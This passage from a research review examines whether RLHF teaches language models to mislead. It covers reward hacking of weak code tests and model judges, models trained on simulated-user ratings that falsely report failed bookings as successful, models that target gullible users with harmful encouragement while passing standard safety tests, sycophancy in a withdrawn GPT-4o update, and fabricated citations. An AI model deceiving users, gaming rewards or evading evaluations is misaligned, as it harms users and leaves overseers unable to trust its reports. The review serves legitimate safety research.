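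Even so, the gain in accuracy would probably have outweighed any such effect. Suppose people had approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before training, the rate Wen and colleagues found for their initial model in this setup. With 51% of answers wrong, approved errors would have made up about 24% of all answers. After training, with 28% wrong, people would have had to approve 85% of the wrong answers to keep that share from falling.

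Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not rerun the task-specific reward either, but they see no reason why it would avoid the same problems, since that reward model was never given a story at any stage. For programming, they made only spot checks. They found that the released starting checkpoint solved 35% of the problems, about as many as the original paper reported, and they counted how many descriptions and sample solutions exceeded the token limits.

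### Was the training standard, and was the effect intended?

Wen and colleagues presented their experiment as a test of "a standard RLHF pipeline". The critics argue that flaws in the setup make it closer to I-Sophistry, which is deliberately induced, than to U-Sophistry, which is unintended. They add that the paper never mentions the cut passages or the text missing from the reward model's input.

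This is not quite right about the missing text. An appendix table in the paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, with no passage. But the table also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The more serious omission is that the table does not report that the code cut the passages, which changed what the policy could learn.

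The critique first appeared online on 1 December 2025, together with the original authors' reply. They wrote that they had set out to study flawed supervision, so the reward's flaws were part of the design. They said they had not intended the deception of human evaluators, since they had not prompted for it, trained on examples of it or rewarded it explicitly. If any hackable reward counted as intentional, they argued, ordinary preference models would too. They also described intent as a spectrum and accepted that people might disagree about where to draw the line.

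This is a good answer to the charge of intent, because U-Sophistry only has to be unintended, and it can be unintended even if the training had a bug or used a deliberately limited reward model. It is a poor answer to the charge that the training was not standard. In their reply, the authors called the work a "model organism", meaning a model built to study a failure under controlled conditions. The paper had made the stronger claim that the behaviour arises from normal practice.

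The authors argued that using a reward model that could not see the passage was a realistic simulation, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document. Some real feedback is probably like this. But the task-specific reward model learned from judgements by people who had no time limit. According to the critics, the earlier study of AI debate that supplied those judgements also gave its judges a tool for verifying quotations. Even a hurried person with the passage open can search it for a quoted sentence, as the evaluators in the 2024 experiment could, but the reward model had no passage to search.

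The reply defends cutting the passages by pointing out that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, including TRLX, the library used in the experiment, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. This does not answer the objection, because cutting the model's input is a different problem from flawed supervision. It limits the information available to the model and leaves the evaluator's abilities unchanged. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would try to avoid removing nine tenths of each story.

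The two groups disagree less about the underlying risk. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in deployed systems optimised for users' reactions. They doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how much the incentive affects ordinary training on hired annotators' judgements. Their doubt is justified on the reading task, where the policy usually could not find the answer and the reward model could not verify it. The human results there still show that training under those conditions can make unsupported arguments more convincing to people with three minutes to check them.

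### A preregistered comparison of weak and strong tests

The critique mostly did not undermine the programming result. It remained unclear whether a weak check teaches a model to exploit the check or only preserves mistakes the model already made. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared training on weak and strong tests, and chose the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

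The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems from a benchmark called MBPP. One version rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. The versions were otherwise identical, and Zhang ran each five times for 400 steps. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates eight programs for each problem and shifts the model towards those that score above the group's average.

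Both versions improved the model slightly. On 292 problems held out from training, all scored with the larger test sets, the strongly tested models scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the result was well within that limit. The experiment was too small to reliably distinguish no loss from a loss of, say, one point.

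The weak tests did reward many bad programs. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests and failed the larger set. Some were acceptable but failed because the larger set had faults, such as tests that rejected correct code or supplied invalid inputs. Zhang classified all 2,821 under written rules and found that 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The figure was 68.84% under the original rules and fell as revisions excused more programs. This audit was exploratory, unlike the preregistered comparison of the two versions. Zhang repeated the design with two other small models and found shares of 45.37% and 62.78%, but examined the model with the higher share less thoroughly.

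If the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests, wrongly rewarded programs should have made up a growing share of all rewarded programs, but they did not. In the main experiment, programs that failed the larger set made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The share was also flat in one of the other two models and fell in the third. Zhang then trained new copies of those two models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The experiment was sensitive enough to make this result informative for one model, but it would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points in the other.

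Zhang also sampled the untrained models, a check missing from the 2024 experiment. On the problems where wrong programs most persistently earned rewards, the untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs. On 9 of 11 such problems, these outputs were at least as common before training as after it, among samples that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. Sixteen samples per problem from the untrained model were enough to predict where false rewards would later occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Training also did not converge on one successful trick, as all 55 truly wrong programs on the problem with the most persistent errors were different.

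This pattern fits selection. A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the wrong one. Both become more common as failing programs become rarer, and the ratio between them stays roughly constant. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, where correct answers and persuasive errors scored equally, errors made up a third of approved answers both before and after training. Learned exploitation would require something that made wrong programs gain on correct ones, such as being easier to find. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every passing program was a false positive, so training on those groups pushed the model only towards wrong programs. This gave the model some opportunity to learn exploitation, but the share of wrong programs among those that passed did not grow.

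Zhang found that the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed constant. This is compatible with the rise in false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured, because they tracked the share of wrong programs that people approved. In the worked example, only the false positive rate rises, because training removes the obvious failures. Zhang's result is therefore consistent with the claim that weak checks can leave behind errors that are harder to catch, but it suggests that a model need not learn anything about the checker for this to happen.

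The evidence covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short problems and at most 800 training steps. Larger models might find ways to exploit weak tests that these could not, and Zhang cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models exploited grading rubrics more as training went on. Unwanted habits can also grow under test-based rewards, so a flat trend is not guaranteed. In *PreciseCoder* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to repair faulty programs with a reward only for passing tests. It left 30.8% of bug-free programs unchanged at the start of training and 20.5% at the end. The model already altered most correct programs before training, so this too could be selection of an existing habit.

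Zhang's experiment also used a test suite instead of human evaluators. Confident comments or tangled code can affect whether a person approves a program, but not whether it passes a test. As an exploratory substitute for human evaluators, Zhang asked stronger models to read programs without running them and tell the wrongly rewarded ones from the correct ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a wrong program as more suspect than a correct one about 89% of the time when a small model had written them, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. MiMo-v2.5-Pro dropped from 79% to 64%. The two models did about equally badly when they judged each other's programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the stronger models' errors and not from leniency towards their own work.

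## Evidence from simulated users, model judges and released models

Wen and colleagues paid people to check answers. Chatbot users also rate answers, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they aren't paid to check them and often can't see what the chatbot did. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model might learn from such ratings by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Micah Carroll, one of the paper's two lead authors, later co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

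### Thumbs-up from simulated users

In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. Williams and colleagues counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then adjusted the model with KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples and does not need pairs of answers to the same prompt. They used four settings:

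- Therapy talk: the user describes a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and wants encouragement.
- Booking assistance: the user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error.
- Action advice: the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, and may then do it before giving further ratings.
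- Political questions: the user asks about a political topic in a way that gives away an opinion.

The experiments used language models in place of human raters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users in three settings, and GPT-4o-mini played them in the action-advice setting. GPT-4o-mini also judged how harmful most of the replies were.

Within a few rounds of training, the model began encouraging harmful plans and agreeing with extreme political views. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction asked about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to make the inventory look normal. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under the same training.

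The booking setting is the most relevant to misleading answers. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to avoid mentioning it by claiming the booking had succeeded, trying to talk the user out of booking, or acting as if it had not yet tried to book, for example by asking for more details. The error message was in the model's context when it claimed success, so missing information does not explain the false claim. The user is in a similar position to the evaluator with the incomplete log in Lang and colleagues' theory, and the false claims fit that theory's definition of deception, which does not require intent.

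### Targeting the users who can be exploited

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population in which most users gave good ratings to sound advice and only an exploitable minority rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

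A model might treat gullible users differently because of something it learned before this training. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which user profiles differed only in favourite colour, with half the users liking red and half liking blue. Only the users who liked red rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned this distinction faster than the one based on gullibility. The encouragement may have been a rare behaviour that training amplified, but that would not explain why the model reserved it for users who liked red. This is good evidence of learned exploitation, since training tied the model's behaviour to a cue about who was rating it. But the model could have learned this by simply associating the colour with a style of reply, without representing what the user believes.

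In another version, the two kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the exploitable users and 20% of the others.

Targeting also made the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The test prompts did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

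Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. In some cases, it said it would manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

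### Mixed results from two safeguards

The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell very little. But the model scored better on the standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of its four versions was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New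 York in such weather. The tool's error message also included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which may have made this tactic easier to learn.

### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Users rate conversations they took part in, so the model can draw on their messages and on anything stored from earlier chats. It usually has no information about a paid annotator, unless the annotator chats with it directly, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. The targeting result therefore does not carry over to most annotator-based training. The booking result might, because annotators, like users, may be unable to see the tool's output.

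Williams and colleagues built the simulated users to be exploitable, so one could object that it is no surprise that training exploited them. They concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a tool that always fails and harmful actions that reliably turn out well. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that real people sometimes reward validation, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or cannot see what the chatbot did. The 2% result means that such people need not be common for the behaviour to emerge.

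This answers the objection that most users are not so easily fooled. But real exploitable users may not reward harmful replies as consistently as the simulated ones did, and their profiles may not identify them as clearly. The simulated ratings were also the only reward in the main experiments, whereas a company may combine user ratings with other rewards that discourage flattery. The experiments provide strong evidence of how training on exploitable feedback affects a model, but little evidence of how much of that feedback real users give.

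### Inflated scores without any training

A model can also come to satisfy a flawed judge within a single conversation. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one language model acted as judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and as author, rewriting it. Human graders with a background in the humanities then scored every version on the judge's criteria. Three graders scored each version, and none saw two versions of the same essay.

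With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the people did. In the last round, human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both human and judge scores kept rising. GPT-4 also scored its revisions too generously, but the human scores for its later versions went up, so the two sets of scores diverged less.

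Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, because the score rose without a matching rise in quality and without any change to the model's weights. They suggest that author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a separate GPT-3.5 judge, given each essay without the earlier conversation, scored close to the human graders. Shared context seems to matter more. When author and judge had the same number of earlier rounds in context, the judge's scores diverged from the human graders' scores, and they diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one had more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although with 23 essays per condition the test could have missed a modest gap.

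The experiment produced inflated scores without RLHF or any other weight updates. It gives no evidence of deception, since the author was following the judge's suggestions and the essays contained no false claims about their own quality. In their review of related work, Pan and colleagues describe concurrent research that applied the idea to harmful side effects and found, using simulated humans, that repeatedly revising tweets for engagement also made them more toxic.

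### Models before and after preference training

A more direct way to study RLHF is to compare a model's claims before and after it. *Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, did this with a shopping assistant trained to maximise users' immediate satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as an OLED screen, and the assistant's instructions stated that the cheapest product had it, stated that it did not, or did not specify either way. A language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows.

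| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To check whether the assistant had merely become confused, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features and took the probability of its answer as its belief. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the assistant's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. An index of 0 means that its assertions perfectly follow its beliefs (or perfectly reverse them, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means that the two are uncorrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The beliefs remained fairly accurate, so the assistant had mostly stopped reporting what it could still answer correctly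 in the multiple-choice questions.

That makes "mislead" a reasonable description of the false claims about missing features, though a habit of saying yes to customers could also produce them. The training was also narrower than ordinary chat training. On two broader sets of questions, four kinds of misleading language became about 4% to 10% more frequent, compared with 27% to 58% in the shopping task. A language model also did this judging, and it agreed with the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, though the raters often disagreed with one another.

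The shopping models came from an earlier project, *RLHS*, in which Liang and colleagues (2024) also trained a version on ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. In a study with real users, this version helped people reach their goals better than the one trained with ordinary RLHF, and people were also more satisfied with it. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that ordinary RLHF rewards satisfaction before the customer can discover the truth.

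Results from released models are less consistent. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models hold conversations in which one tried to persuade or bargain with the other. Another model estimated the listener's beliefs and scored how far the conversation had moved them from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more misleading conversations. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated with these scores at 0.79.

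| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, base → instruct | Llama-3.1-70B, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a buyer to view a house | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Asking for a charity donation | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

The trained models misled the listener less in the two cooperative tasks, nutrition and charity, and more when selling a house. Abdulhai and colleagues write that trained models often became more deceptive in bargaining too, but their bargaining scores fell for one of these two pairs and did not change for the other. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often they deceive. The raw measure is negative when a conversation leaves the listener better informed, so if the researchers rescaled it linearly, a score of 0.5 would mean no net change in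 how well informed the listener was.

They also trained a model specifically to mislead less in the house task, which lowered its score to 0.11. The model became somewhat worse at the task, and the same model-based measure served as both the reward and the test, so some of the gain could come from satisfying the measure rather than misleading less. Still, reinforcement learning can evidently increase or reduce misleading behavior, depending on what it rewards.

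Comparing a base model with a released one cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because the released model has also learned to follow instructions from example answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a preregistered study, separated these stages by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 checkpoints from three families of open models. Each family included the base model, a version trained on example answers, a version trained on preferences and the final release. The study used databases and a language model with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

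On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases. Most of the rise happened by the end of training on example answers, before preference training. Across all questions, the odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base models after training on example answers, and 17 times both after preference training and in the final releases. Preference training may have added to the problem, but it was not the main source. Part of the overall rise comes from base models rarely citing anything. They gave citations in 5% to 21% of answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the final releases.

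Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest for the little-cited works, where a model is unlikely to remember the right citation but an invented one looks just as good. The result was null. The odds of fabrication rose an estimated 9% more per training stage for these works than for the others (95% interval −2% to 21%). After Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the estimated difference was −7% (−14% to 1%).

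When Naboulsi asked the trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated one rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. A reward that favoured well-sourced answers could explain this, but so could ordinary instruction-following, since a model asked for sources it cannot look up may invent them. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations. It scored the final release higher than the base model in 86% of pairs, but in only about 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would therefore favour the model that fabricates more, though the study does not show that any real reward model did this.

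A test by Naboulsi of a model's internal activations is relevant to the failed detector in the 2024 experiment, although Naboulsi does not claim deception. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on general true and false statements could not pick out fabricated citations, but a probe trained on citations ranked a fabricated one as more suspect than a real one about 89% of the time. A general lie detector can therefore fail even when the activations contain a usable signal. That signal does not necessarily mean that the model represents the citation as false.

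The measurements have sizeable errors. The automated checks found 78% of the citations that Naboulsi, the only human checker, had marked as fabricated. Partway through the study, the language model used in these checks also became more likely to label citations as fabricated, although Naboulsi found no sign that this affected the comparison between training stages.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

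OpenAI used real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also reported that the model's memory of a user could make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. This memory resembles the user profiles in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

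Before the update's release, OpenAI tried it with a small share of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. The company's automated tests also generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking future releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

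The case confirms that real users can approve of a model whose behaviour its developer then judges to be worse. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's account also concerns flattery and encouragement, and includes no measurement of whether users ended up with more false beliefs.
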